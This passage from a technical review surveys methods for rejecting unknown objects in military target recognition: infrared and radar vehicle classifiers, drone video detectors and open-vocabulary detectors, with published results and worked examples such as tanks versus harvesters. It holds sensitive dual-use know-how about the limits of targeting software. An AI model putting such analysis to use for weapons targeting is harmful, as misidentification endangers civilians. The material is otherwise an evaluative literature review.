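The same ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.80 when the tracked vehicles were unknown, but 0.53, little better than guessing, when the wheeled vehicles were unknown. Swapping the known and unknown groups changed the result more than most changes of method do. A developer could conclude that softmax rejection works tolerably well on infrared images after testing only the second division, or that it is useless after testing only the third.

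SCOUR had the highest AUROC in all three divisions, but it was not always the best at naming known vehicles. With wheeled vehicles as the known group, its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 75.9% for the ordinary classifier and 79.6% for class anchor clustering, a method that trains each category to form a tight group. However, class anchor clustering had an AUROC of only 0.53 in that test. Choosing between the two would mean deciding how many misnamed known vehicles to accept in return for better rejection.

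A more accurate classifier did not necessarily reject unknown objects better. In the first division, replacing SCOUR's small network with a larger one, ResNet-18, raised accuracy on known vehicles from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82.

Cuellar and colleagues' comparison with other methods needs some caution. In their results for everyday photographs, each of the three competing methods has the same digits for accuracy and AUROC, such as 78.13% and 0.7813. Two different measures are unlikely to match this closely three times, so this is probably a copying error. The infrared figures do not have this problem.

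### Ships and drone radio signals

Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, used satellite photographs and a classifier that separates ships from clutter, meaning other things that could look like a ship. They compared OpenMax with two kinds of yes-or-no classifier, including the one from Safaei and colleagues, and found that both identified unknown images better than OpenMax did. The Safaei method has thus improved on OpenMax with a second sensor and a very different kind of target. Warner and Patel see its purpose as helping an operator judge whether to believe the classifier's answer.

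Radio receivers can identify a drone from the signals that carry its video and flight commands. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) designed a classifier for this, mainly to find unauthorised drones near mobile phone networks. They trained it on known drones, then used another neural network to generate artificial signals. They kept the signals that the classifier got wrong and retrained only its last layer with these as examples of unknown drones. A version of OpenMax then made the final decision. On a public dataset of 25 drone types, accuracy was 95.1% in the closed-set test and 96.1% in the open-set test.

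Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid the loss of accuracy on known drones seen in earlier open-set methods, and the two figures suggest they largely succeeded. Like Safaei and colleagues' six-way accuracy, though, the overall figure doesn't show what share of unknown drones was rejected. A radio classifier also recognises the transmitter, not the aircraft. If someone fits a new airframe with a radio from a listed drone, the classifier may report the listed drone, and it has no signal to classify if a drone doesn't transmit.

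### The ground around the vehicle

A rejection test is supposed to measure whether software detects that a vehicle is unfamiliar, but in radar images the software may be responding partly to the ground. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share background patterns that help to identify the vehicle. Shaya measured this effect with a modern network by covering either the vehicle or everything around it in both the training and test images.

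The experiment also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types recorded in five scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, was partly a response to the field's dependence on old data. It found that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still relied on MSTAR.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
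| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network still classified almost three quarters of MSTAR vehicles correctly when the vehicles were hidden. In new scenes, accuracy rose by eight percentage points when the images showed only the vehicle, without the background. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied even more on the background in the same-scene tests and also performed poorly in new scenes.

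Shaya did not test rejection, but the results cast doubt on rejection tests that use MSTAR. If each listed vehicle comes with a recognisable patch of ground, a held-out vehicle may come with an unfamiliar one, and a score could reject the vehicle because of the ground. The AUROC would then overstate how well the score separates listed from unlisted vehicles by their own appearance. In an operation, listed and unlisted vehicles can stand on the same field, and both may stand on ground the software has never seen. The score could then reject listed tanks along with the harvesters. Repeating the rejection test with the vehicles hidden would be a simple check. If the AUROC stayed well above 0.5, the ground would account for some of the result.

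### Gaps in a radar library

In another experiment, Shaya examined listed vehicles that lacked training images from a particular angle. This problem is common in practice because a military library may cover most vehicles from most angles but have gaps.

The network was trained on images of 40 vehicle types taken at 15° below the horizontal and tested on images taken at 60°. With no training images from 60°, it named 22.4% correctly. When Shaya replaced half the training images of 30 types with images from 60°, accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9.0%. The network labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30. It seems to have learned to associate the 60° view with the types it had seen at that angle.

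With a gap of only 15°, from 30° to 45°, the same change lowered accuracy on the missing types slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%. The danger is therefore greatest when a library covers some vehicles well but has no images of others from near the required angle. Users might trust the software at that angle because it would perform well on the covered vehicles.

Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted only which names the network chose, not how confident it was. A rejection score might therefore still catch some of the errors. If a vehicle is not in the label set, any name the network chose for it would be wrong.

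### From test collections to operations

Openness is one indication of how much easier these tests are than real use. Safaei and colleagues trained on five categories and tested on eight, so openness was 1 − √(10/13), or about 12%. For Giusti and colleagues' eight known and two unknown vehicles, it was 6%. If the five-category classifier had to work among 100 kinds of object, openness would be 1 − √(10/105), or 69%. With 95 unknown kinds instead of three, at least one is much more likely to closely resemble a target. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) argues that a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as a system encounters more new unknown targets.

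The tests also skip the step of finding the object, where Montoya and colleagues' detectors missed most unknowns. Safaei and colleagues cut each vehicle out of its image using the box supplied in the dataset, and MSTAR images are already centred on a vehicle, so the classifier always receives the unknown object. Radar researchers have begun to address this. *OSAD* (Xiao, Li and Wang, 2024) covers the detection of unknown aircraft in whole radar images.

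For these reasons, an AUROC of 0.9 on one of these collections is not a reasonable forecast of performance in an operation. Thresholds are even less likely to carry over, since they depend on the scores of listed vehicles, which may change with the ground, the angle and the individual vehicle. Rankings of methods are weak evidence when the methods differ as little as they do on Safaei and colleagues' combined images.

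Some findings should hold more widely because their causes also exist in the field. Distant vehicles cover fewer pixels on any camera, so rejection will probably get worse with distance in drone video too. The large effect of swapping the known and unknown groups is also likely to recur, so a military buyer should ask for results on the confusers expected in the area, such as farm machinery, as well as an average over random choices.

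ATRNet-STAR would allow a harder test than the usual one. Developers could train on 30 of its vehicle types in two scenes, then test on all 40 in the other three. They would have to report how many listed vehicles the software rejected because the scene was new, and how many unlisted ones it accepted. Shaya's results suggest that many methods would do badly. Even without a rejection step, the network recognised fewer than a quarter of listed vehicles in new scenes.

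Shaya proposes a rule for handling gaps in a library without a rejection score. A radar operator normally knows the angle from which an image was taken. The software can compare that angle with the library angles for each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if even the closest one differs too much. The rule cannot detect that a vehicle is unlisted, but it can flag an identification based on library images taken from the wrong angle.

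## Why rejection methods miss unknown objects

In the infrared tests, one classifier rejected unlisted tracked vehicles fairly well but did little better than guessing when the unlisted vehicles were wheeled. A new scoring formula may not fix such failures, because every score depends on the features the network has learned. Rejection is also difficult because unknown objects are hard to define and may seldom appear.

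### Missing familiar features

Training gives a network features that separate its listed categories. A network trained on tanks, trucks and artillery will probably learn a feature that responds to turrets, because turrets help to tell tanks from trucks. Training does nothing to produce a feature for the wide cutting header on the front of a harvester, because no labelled vehicle has such a header.

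In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that rejecting objects whose highest logit is low works mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, not that new ones are present. On this account, a harvester gets a low "tank" logit if it doesn't activate the features for a turret and a gun. If it does activate them, the classifier can accept it as a tank despite its header, the wide cutting unit at the front that no tank has.

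Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight everyday categories, such as aeroplane, dog and train. They blurred the objects in copies of the photographs but left the backgrounds sharp, so any feature whose activity changed had to respond at least partly to the object. They then worked out why the top logit was lower than usual in 857 images from seven unlisted categories. In the image with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to a listed object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 points of the drop, while all other features that respond to objects accounted for 1.3. Across the 857 images, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the top logit.

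If the hypothesis is right, the highest logit should detect unknown objects better than the Mahalanobis distance, which counts every feature whether or not it matters to the predicted category. The highest logit did better in all five of Dietterich and Guyer's comparisons. With ten listed and ten unlisted categories from the same collection of small photographs, its AUROC was 0.757, compared with 0.540 for the distance. The distance had performed much better in Lee and colleagues' test, where the unknowns were house numbers from a different dataset.

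Hiding part of a listed object should also make it look unknown. When Dietterich and Guyer replaced the listed objects with blurred copies, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Software may therefore reject a tank as unknown when a camouflage net hides its identifying features.

The hypothesis also implies that training on more categories should help, because telling them apart requires more specific features. Adding 80 categories to the ten listed ones raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten original logits. Switching from softmax to the highest logit gave a much smaller gain on the same photographs, from 0.726 to 0.757. Like Pritt's result with ground graders, this supports labelling civilian vehicles in the training images.

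Even with the extra categories, the network did not represent the unknown objects well, and they still activated fewer features than listed objects did. Dietterich and Guyer suggest looking for regions that clearly contain something of interest but activate few familiar features. NAN-SPOT works similarly, using a separate object score.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure new features directly. They used a type of network whose calculation for each image reduces to a linear function, which shows how much of the image the output depends on. They treated the part of the image that this function doesn't explain as novel. Adding this measure to a distance score cut the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests, but raised average AUROC over eight datasets by only about 0.01.

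### Responses that the last layer discards

A network may respond to an unfamiliar feature and then lose the response in its last layer. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, call this the attenuation hypothesis. The last layer calculates each logit by multiplying every feature f_i by a weight and adding the results, usually with a constant:

z_k = Σ w_ki f_i

If a feature is useless for recognising category k, training tends to push its weight for that category towards zero. Suppose a network has learned a glass-cab feature that helps it to recognise trucks. With invented numbers, and leaving out the constant, the "tank" logits of a tank and a harvester might be:

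| Feature | Weight for "tank" | Activity for a tank | Activity for a harvester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turret-like shape | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Tracks | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Glass cab | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| "Tank" logit | | 4.25 | 4.05 |

The harvester's glass cab produces 50 times as much activity as anything similar on the tank, but adds only 0.05 to the logit. The harvester and the tank therefore have almost equal logits, and no logit threshold will separate the two objects well.

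The COSTARR method compares an image's features with the average for the predicted category, before and after applying the weights, and multiplies the resulting similarity by a rescaled logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For one category, the average logit was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently mistook for them. The average COSTARR scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

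In the main tests, the researchers set each threshold beforehand using separate images, then measured accuracy on a mixture of known and unknown objects. When the unknown objects came from NINCO, a dataset built to avoid overlap with ImageNet's categories, COSTARR was the most accurate of six methods on all five networks, beating the next best by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested whether the method needs both sets of features. On ResNet-50, an older network, a combined measure of naming and rejection was 0.365 with only the weighted features, 0.681 with only the unweighted features and 0.699 with the full method. On Hiera-H, a newer network, the figures were 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812. Combining the two sets therefore helped much less on the newer network, where either set alone did almost as well.

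COSTARR can only recover responses the network already produces. A network trained on 1,000 categories has features for many kinds of object, and Rabinowitz and colleagues found that each feature had a high weight for at least one category. A network trained only on tanks, trucks and artillery probably has fewer features that respond to a harvester's cab or header.

### Uncertainty and distance are not novelty

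Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that adjusting the scores used by rejection methods cannot solve the problem of missed unknown objects, because these scores don't measure the probability that an object belongs to an unlisted category. Softmax and other logit-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about which listed name to choose, and distance scores measure how unusual an object's features are.

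Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the listed categories with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network could recognise cats by features that dogs share, such as fur, because airplanes and trucks don't have them. Similarly, a network trained to separate tanks only from trucks and towed guns could rely on tracks, which bulldozers also have.

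Uncertainty can also be high for listed objects. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several listed categories, and networks' predictions were more uncertain for these than for other ImageNet images. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A box around a truck towing a gun could cause the same problem, since "truck" and "artillery" would both be reasonable answers.

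Li and colleagues then tested how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the score. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both known and unknown images. A real system would not have labels for the unknown ones. They tested it on ImageNet-OOD, a set of unlisted categories that is hard to separate from ImageNet's. Even with the largest network they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but the experiment shows only that a linear classifier could not remove it, and a more complex one might do better.

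Actual rejection scores did worse than the oracle, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated known from unknown images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wild species. A developer who tunes a score on harvesters could likewise make it worse at rejecting some other machine.

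Even a perfect statistical model of the known objects would not remove this dependence on the unknowns. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single measurement, x, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for known objects and 2 for unknown ones. Under a perfect model of the known objects, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, although an unknown object is far more likely to produce 2. Rejecting values that are unusual under this model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Rejecting high values of x gives 0.92, but a developer would need to know that unknown objects tend to have higher values. If their mean were −2, the same rule would do much worse than guessing.

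Li and colleagues also tested adding an "unknown" category. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unknown objects. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Confident errors on near unknowns

When an unknown object resembles a known class, a network sometimes mislabels it with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Such errors are especially harmful if analysts review only low-confidence detections.

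*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) separately measures how often a rejection method accepts unknown images to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9. One test used photographs of 50 aircraft variants in the classifier's label set and 50 outside it. With ResNet-50 and softmax rejection, the system accepted 48.4% of the confident unknowns. With DINOv2, a stronger general-purpose image model, it accepted 86.9%. The share of known aircraft that it accepted and named correctly also rose, from 10.1% to 49.5%.

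Each model is confident about a different set of images, so the two percentages have different denominators and don't show that the stronger model accepted more unknown aircraft overall. The ResNet-50 system is also a poor baseline because it failed on nine out of ten listed aircraft. Still, the result shows that a large improvement in the image model can leave most of the confident errors in place.

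Chen and colleagues propose a method, EGUR-A, that checks whether the object fits its predicted category. For example, it tests whether the object lies close to training examples of that category, and closer to them than to examples of any other. One bad result raises the estimated risk even if the others are good. EGUR-A combines these checks with a measure of how far the object lies from the known images in general.

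Chen and colleagues compared the methods with each set to reject 69.8% of listed aircraft. EGUR-A then accepted 7.1% of the confident unknowns, compared with 9.7% for the best competing method and 32.6% for softmax. However, a tank detector that marked more than two thirds of tanks as unknown would be of little use for finding them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that EGUR-A cannot separate unknown objects whose features completely overlap with those of a listed category.

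### Whether better classifiers reject better

These results seem to conflict with evidence that accurate classifiers are better at rejection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained classifiers with three methods on standard collections of small images. The correlation between accuracy on listed categories and AUROC for rejecting unlisted ones was 0.95.

Vaze and colleagues also showed that ordinary improvements in training can help more than a specialised rejection method. On a test with 20 listed and 180 unlisted categories, longer training, more varied images and similar changes raised the AUROC of softmax rejection from 0.577 to 0.827. The best published result from the specialised methods they compared was 0.793. When they gave a leading specialised method the same improvements, its average result over six tests was almost the same as that of rejection based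 on the highest logit.

The correlation was weaker for networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, at 0.88 for unknowns similar to the listed categories and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40% of this unknown data overlaps with ImageNet's listed categories, so these figures may be unreliable. Li and colleagues found a similar trend in 54 networks, but above about 75% accuracy the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more and depended heavily on the data used for earlier training. Some of the best networks had already trained on the supposedly unknown categories. In the infrared tests, Cuellar and colleagues' larger network was slightly more accurate but clearly worse at rejecting unknown objects.

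Even accurate classifiers had more trouble recognizing unknown objects as unknown when they resembled listed ones. In a test on bird species, Vaze and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.883 for unlisted species that were clearly different from the listed ones and 0.793 for more similar species. On ImageNet, choosing more similar unknowns lowered AUROC by five or six percentage points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. Scheirer and colleagues' openness formula, which only counts categories, would therefore poorly predict how difficult these tests are.

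The findings of Vaze and Chen can both be true. Suppose an old classifier is confident about 100 of 1,000 unknown objects, and the system accepts 50 of those 100. A better classifier is confident about only 40 of the same 1,000 objects, and the system accepts 35 of them. The number of unknown objects accepted with high confidence falls from 50 to 35, but the share accepted among those the classifier is confident about rises from 50% to 88%.

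Improving the classifier is therefore a sensible first step and probably improves rejection on average, but an accurate tank classifier may still fail to reject an unlisted self-propelled gun. Li and colleagues give a sound reason why these scores cannot guarantee rejection. The scores are still useful, because an AUROC of 0.8 or 0.9 is far better than guessing, even if the score measures novelty only indirectly.

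### What counts as an object

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that detecting any unknown object is an ill-posed task, because nothing specifies what counts as an object. They ask whether a car's tyres are separate objects. Drone video raises the same question about a harvester's header, a haystack, a crater or a pile of fence posts.

Ordinary detectors don't need a general definition of an object because their labels specify what to find. Image classifiers don't need one either, since someone has already chosen the image and the classifier only has to accept or reject it. The lack of a definition also makes detectors of unknown objects hard to test. If the testers labelled a harvester but not a haystack, a box around the haystack counts as a false alarm, even though the developers may have wanted the detector to find it.

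Hosoya and colleagues propose limiting unknown objects to a "super-class", a broad group that also contains the listed categories. If the super-class is vehicles and the listed categories include tanks and trucks, the detector should mark a harvester as unknown and ignore a haystack. Testers can then label every vehicle and measure both missed objects and false alarms.

Their simple baseline does this with an ordinary detector. It divides a box's highest category score by its second highest and marks the box as unknown if the ratio is below a limit, which was 4 for one detector tested on vehicles and animals. In the invented drone frame from the first section, the tank's scores of 0.88 and 0.11 give a ratio of 8, so it keeps its label. The harvester seen from the side has scores of 0.62 and 0.21, a ratio of about 3, so it is marked unknown.

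Clearly defining which objects count as unknown makes it possible to measure how well a method detects them, but detecting them can still be hard. On traffic signs, even the best method that Hosoya and colleagues tested had an average precision of 9.9 for unlisted signs, compared with 51.8 for listed ones.

A vehicle super-class also leaves out many unknown objects. It covers an unfamiliar self-propelled gun, but not a mortar on the ground, a tent, a handcart or people mending a roof. Widening it to "anything made by people" would bring back the original problem, because walls, fence posts and tyres would all qualify. Hosoya and colleagues say that the choice of super-class is arbitrary and has no mathematical definition.

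Rejection methods also depend on the training labels. Hosoya and colleagues removed the labels of unlisted vehicles from their training images and noted that the detector might then treat those vehicles as background. A military developer could reduce this risk by labelling every vehicle at least as "vehicle".

### What examples of known objects cannot teach

Even with a clear definition, examples of listed objects may not contain enough information to detect unknown ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended a theoretical analysis they first published in 2022. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known objects, approaches the best achievable result as it receives more examples. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unknown objects under consideration.

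Learning to reject unknown objects reliably has been proved impossible in general if known and unknown objects can produce the same images. Suppose a tank and a harvester seen from high altitude can both appear as the same blurred patch. If most such patches are tanks, accepting them causes fewer errors, and if most are harvesters, rejecting them does. The training data contain no labelled harvesters, so a million more pictures of tanks would not show which is more common.

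Even when known and unknown objects do not overlap, a classifier cannot always learn to detect the unknown ones. Fang and colleagues proved that, for a basic type of neural network, this task is learnable across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee probably has little practical value.

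Detecting unknown objects can be learnable when their images differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style, as those of far unknowns do. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different algorithms for different situations.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. In general, a uniform guarantee requires one number of training examples to be enough for every case, while a non-uniform guarantee lets the number vary. Several cases that are impossible to learn under the uniform requirement become learnable under the non-uniform one. However, a developer who does not know what the unknown objects look like may not know how many examples are enough.

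### When unknown objects are rare

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as unknown objects become rarer. Suppose a detector reports 100,000 objects, of which 100 are unknown, and a filter keeps 95% of the known objects and flags 60% of the unknown ones. The filter correctly flags 60 unknown objects but also wrongly flags 4,995 known ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a military system.

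| Object | Marked "unknown" | Accepted under a listed name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Unknown | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 5,055 | 94,945 | 100,000 |

Only 60 of the 5,055 alarms, about 1.2%, are correct. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need 14 hours to check them all, and the classifier would still have given 40 unknown objects a name from its list. The assumed 60% is also higher than the average Li and colleagues found. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknown images, softmax rejection caught an average of only 33.5% of the unknown images at the threshold that kept 95% of known images.

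This problem is hard to see in test collections because such a large share of their objects are unknown. Giusti and colleagues' radar test had 434 images of known vehicles and 104 of unknown ones. On that collection, the same filter would produce about 84 alarms, and 62 of them (74%) would be correct. AUROC would not show the difference because it does not depend on the share of unknown objects, as Fang and colleagues point out.

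A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer unknown objects. For half the alarms to be right while the filter still caught 60 unknowns, it could wrongly reject only 60 of the 99,900 known objects, so it would have to accept 99.94% of them. Analysts could instead check the most suspicious objects first. This would help find unknown objects with extreme scores, but if the queue started with the lowest softmax confidence, the near unknowns that received high confidence in Chen and colleagues' tests would be close to the end.

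Combining detections of the same vehicle could help more. A vehicle that stays in view for a minute may produce hundreds of detections, but an analyst needs to check it only once. Software could also wait to alert the analyst until it has rejected the vehicle in several frames. This would help less than if the frames were independent tests, because a tank half hidden by a net may look unfamiliar in all of them.

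Unknown objects can be common. On a busy road, a detector trained only on military vehicles might draw most of its boxes around civilian vehicles. If 50,000 of the 100,000 detections were of unknown objects, the same filter would raise 32,500 alarms, and 92% of them would be correct. It would also leave 20,000 unknown objects labelled as tanks, trucks or artillery.

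## Detectors that take their categories as text

Training fixes the label set of an ordinary detector, but an open-vocabulary detector takes its categories as text each time someone uses it. An operator who notices harvesters in a video can type "combine harvester" and search for them seconds later, without collecting images or retraining the detector. The list of names the operator enters is called the query set.

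These detectors must choose among the names in their query set, so they cannot correctly name an object that the operator left out. This is true even if the object appeared in their training data, which consists of very large collections of images and text from the internet and probably includes most kinds of object that people write about.

### Matching regions to names

An open-vocabulary detector uses one network to turn each image region into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another to turn each category name into an embedding of the same length. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. In use, the software compares a region's embedding, e, with the embedding t_k of each name in the query set:

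s_k = cos(e, t_k)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector gives the region the name with the highest similarity.

Suppose a region of an image shows a harvester, and its similarity is 0.24 to "tank", 0.22 to "truck" and 0.17 to "artillery". The software labels it a tank. CLIP, the image-and-text model behind many of these detectors, multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, which gives "tank" a probability of 0.88. If the operator adds "combine harvester" to the list and its similarity is 0.31, the region gets the correct name with a probability above 0.99. Adding the name changes only the list, not the network's weights or the region's embedding.

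*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of detector. Alignment-based detectors, such as OWLv2, process the image and the category names separately. Fusion-based detectors, such as Grounding DINO and GLIP, mix the names into the image features before scoring any boxes, so adding "harvester" to the list can change the score for "tank".

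### Objects missing from the query set

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of how these models handle objects outside the query set. They tested six classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and seven detectors on 4,952 COCO photographs. They ran each image once with the full list of categories and once with a list that left out everything labelled in that image, so every prediction in the second run was an open-set error.

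The researchers then tried to separate the correct predictions of the first run from the errors of the second with scores such as the highest softmax probability. Even with the best score for each classifier, 42% to 54% of the accepted predictions were open-set errors at the threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions. Without a threshold, the share would have been 56% to 62%, so the threshold helped only a little. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted predictions correct would have discarded at least 88% of the correct predictions.

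The detectors made between about 20 and 300 open-set errors per image. Miller and colleagues set no minimum score, so these counts include many boxes that an analyst would never see. Two detectors averaged exactly 300 errors per image and two others exactly 100, which suggests that a limit on the number of boxes determined their counts. The results with a score threshold are more informative, and at most 22% of the accepted boxes were correct when the threshold kept 95% of correct detections.

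Putting every noun in the query set may not solve this problem. Miller and colleagues tried a version of this by adding categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. As the list grew, the classifiers became worse both at naming listed objects and at separating them from unlisted ones.

Researchers also added meaningless words such as "braxl" to the label list, so that an unknown object could match something other than a listed name. With 2,500 such words, the classifier ImageBind made 22,872 open-set errors instead of 50,000, but its accuracy on listed categories fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Detectors responded inconsistently. Adding 100 random embeddings to one of them, Detic, removed all its open-set errors but also reduced its correct detections from 14,670 to 371.

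### How the other names change the result

A detector can also report a listed object in an image that contains none. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) gives the example of a tractor reported in a picture of a dog. The researchers, from the Dutch defence and research organisation TNO, trace these confident errors to the layers that fuse text with image features. Standard benchmarks hide the problem because almost all of their images contain at least one listed category. In surveillance video, frames without a target are probably much more common.

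Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, measured what happens when a user names only a few of the objects in a scene. They gave detectors eight of COCO's 80 category names and counted how often a box with one of those names covered an object from the other 72. This happened to 52 of every 100 such objects with the large version of Grounding DINO, and to 58 with LLMDet, a related detector. The count includes any box with a score above 0.05, so a higher threshold would remove some of the errors. In one photograph, Grounding DINO labeled a vase a bowl with a score of 0.29.

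The short list also made Grounding DINO worse at finding the eight named categories. Average precision on them was 72.0 when the detector received all 80 names and 55.8 when it received just those eight. To find out why, the researchers added names to the detector's input but did not allow it to report them. Adding names of objects present in the image recovered 12.4 points, while adding the same number of names of absent objects recovered 0.65.

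Their remedy, NoM, uses this result. CLIP selects the eight names, out of 1,203, that best match the image. The software removes any closely related to the user's query and gives the rest to the detector as context, but the detector can report only the names the user asked for. NoM reduced misnamed objects from 52 to 11 per 100 for Grounding DINO and from 58 to 25 per 100 for LLMDet.

For the query "tank, truck, artillery", NoM might add "tractor" and "barn", which could stop the detector from calling a tractor a tank, but the detector would still not report the tractor. The filter may also remove some of the most useful names, because it drops any name that contains a queried one. A query for "truck", for example, would exclude "garbage truck".

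The wording of the query can also affect accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested detectors on forest images taken from about the height of a low-flying drone, to simulate a search for missing people. GLIP's average precision for people was 48.6 when "person" was the only name in the query, and between 55.8 and 58.7 when the query also named one belonging, such as a hat or a bag. OWLv2 scored 58.0 with every query, as expected from a detector that processes each name separately. Adding names seldom made a detector miss someone it had found using "person" alone.

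Replacing a name with a near-synonym could do more damage. When the query contained "hiker" instead of "person", GLIP's average precision fell from 56.8 to 22.2. Further training on forest images raised the figure for "person" to 67.9, but the figure for "hiker" fell slightly to 20.7. An operator who types "armoured vehicle" may likewise get very different results from one who types "tank", and tests with one wording may not predict results with the other.

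### Models that can answer "not present"

Some newer models decide separately whether the named thing is in the image at all. One is SAM 3, a model from Meta that finds and outlines every object matching a short phrase. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, calculate the score of each candidate object i as

score_i = p(present) × p(match_i | present)

The first factor is a single probability for the whole image. If the model gives only a 0.05 probability that the image contains a tank, a harvester that matches "tank" with a probability of 0.70 gets a final score of 0.035, and the software reports nothing.

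SAM 3 learned to judge whether a named object is present partly from hard negatives, phrases for absent things that are easy to mistake for something in the image. Carion and colleagues scored these yes-or-no judgements with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. Training with 30 hard negatives per image raised the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.68. In a separate experiment, adding the presence judgement itself to the model's design raised it from 0.77 to 0.82, so the hard negatives seem to have mattered more. On a benchmark that combines presence judgements with the quality of the outlines, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the strongest earlier detector and 72.8 for people.

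This improves on the detectors in Miller and colleagues' test, but the formula limits the gain. If a real tank stands near the harvester, p(present) may be 0.98, which gives the harvester a score of 0.69. The presence judgement helps most in images without a target and hardly at all when a target appears with a similar unlisted object.

The presence score can also hide real targets. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that the score suppressed detection of camouflaged objects that another output of the same network had located. It could also suppress detection of a tank under a camouflage net.

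Users can also draw a box around one example of the object they want to find. On COCO photographs that contained the object, SAM 3 reached an average precision of 76.8 with one example and 58.8 with a text phrase. An example could help detect an improvised vehicle that has no established name, although someone has to spot the first one.

Knowing that no tank is present is different from reporting an unlisted object. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, argue that open-vocabulary detectors cannot do the latter by themselves because they depend entirely on category names. Their method builds on detectors that also compare each region with descriptions of attributes such as shape, texture and material. These detectors calculate the probability that a region shows an unknown object as

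P_unknown = u × a × (1 − max p_k)

Here u is the network's own score for "unknown", a is the strongest match to any attribute, and max p_k is the highest softmax probability among the listed categories. If u is 0.9, a is 0.8 and the region gets 0.70 for "tank", P_unknown is 0.22. An unlisted object that resembles a tank can therefore lose most of its "unknown" score. CODE softens this penalty when the two most likely categories have similar probabilities. On a benchmark with five kinds of image, including aerial ones, its average precision was 21.7 for unknown objects, 2.6 points above the previous best, and 40.8 for known ones.

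### Results on military and aerial images

Most of these tests used everyday photographs, but Liezenga and colleagues tested off-the-shelf detectors on STORE, a private collection of military footage that could not have been in any model's training data. They used 3,316 frames with 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles labelled. The aerial footage came from a military site in France, and the ground-level footage came from near Kongsberg in Norway. The military vehicles included T-62 and T-72 tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, troop carriers and self-propelled howitzers.

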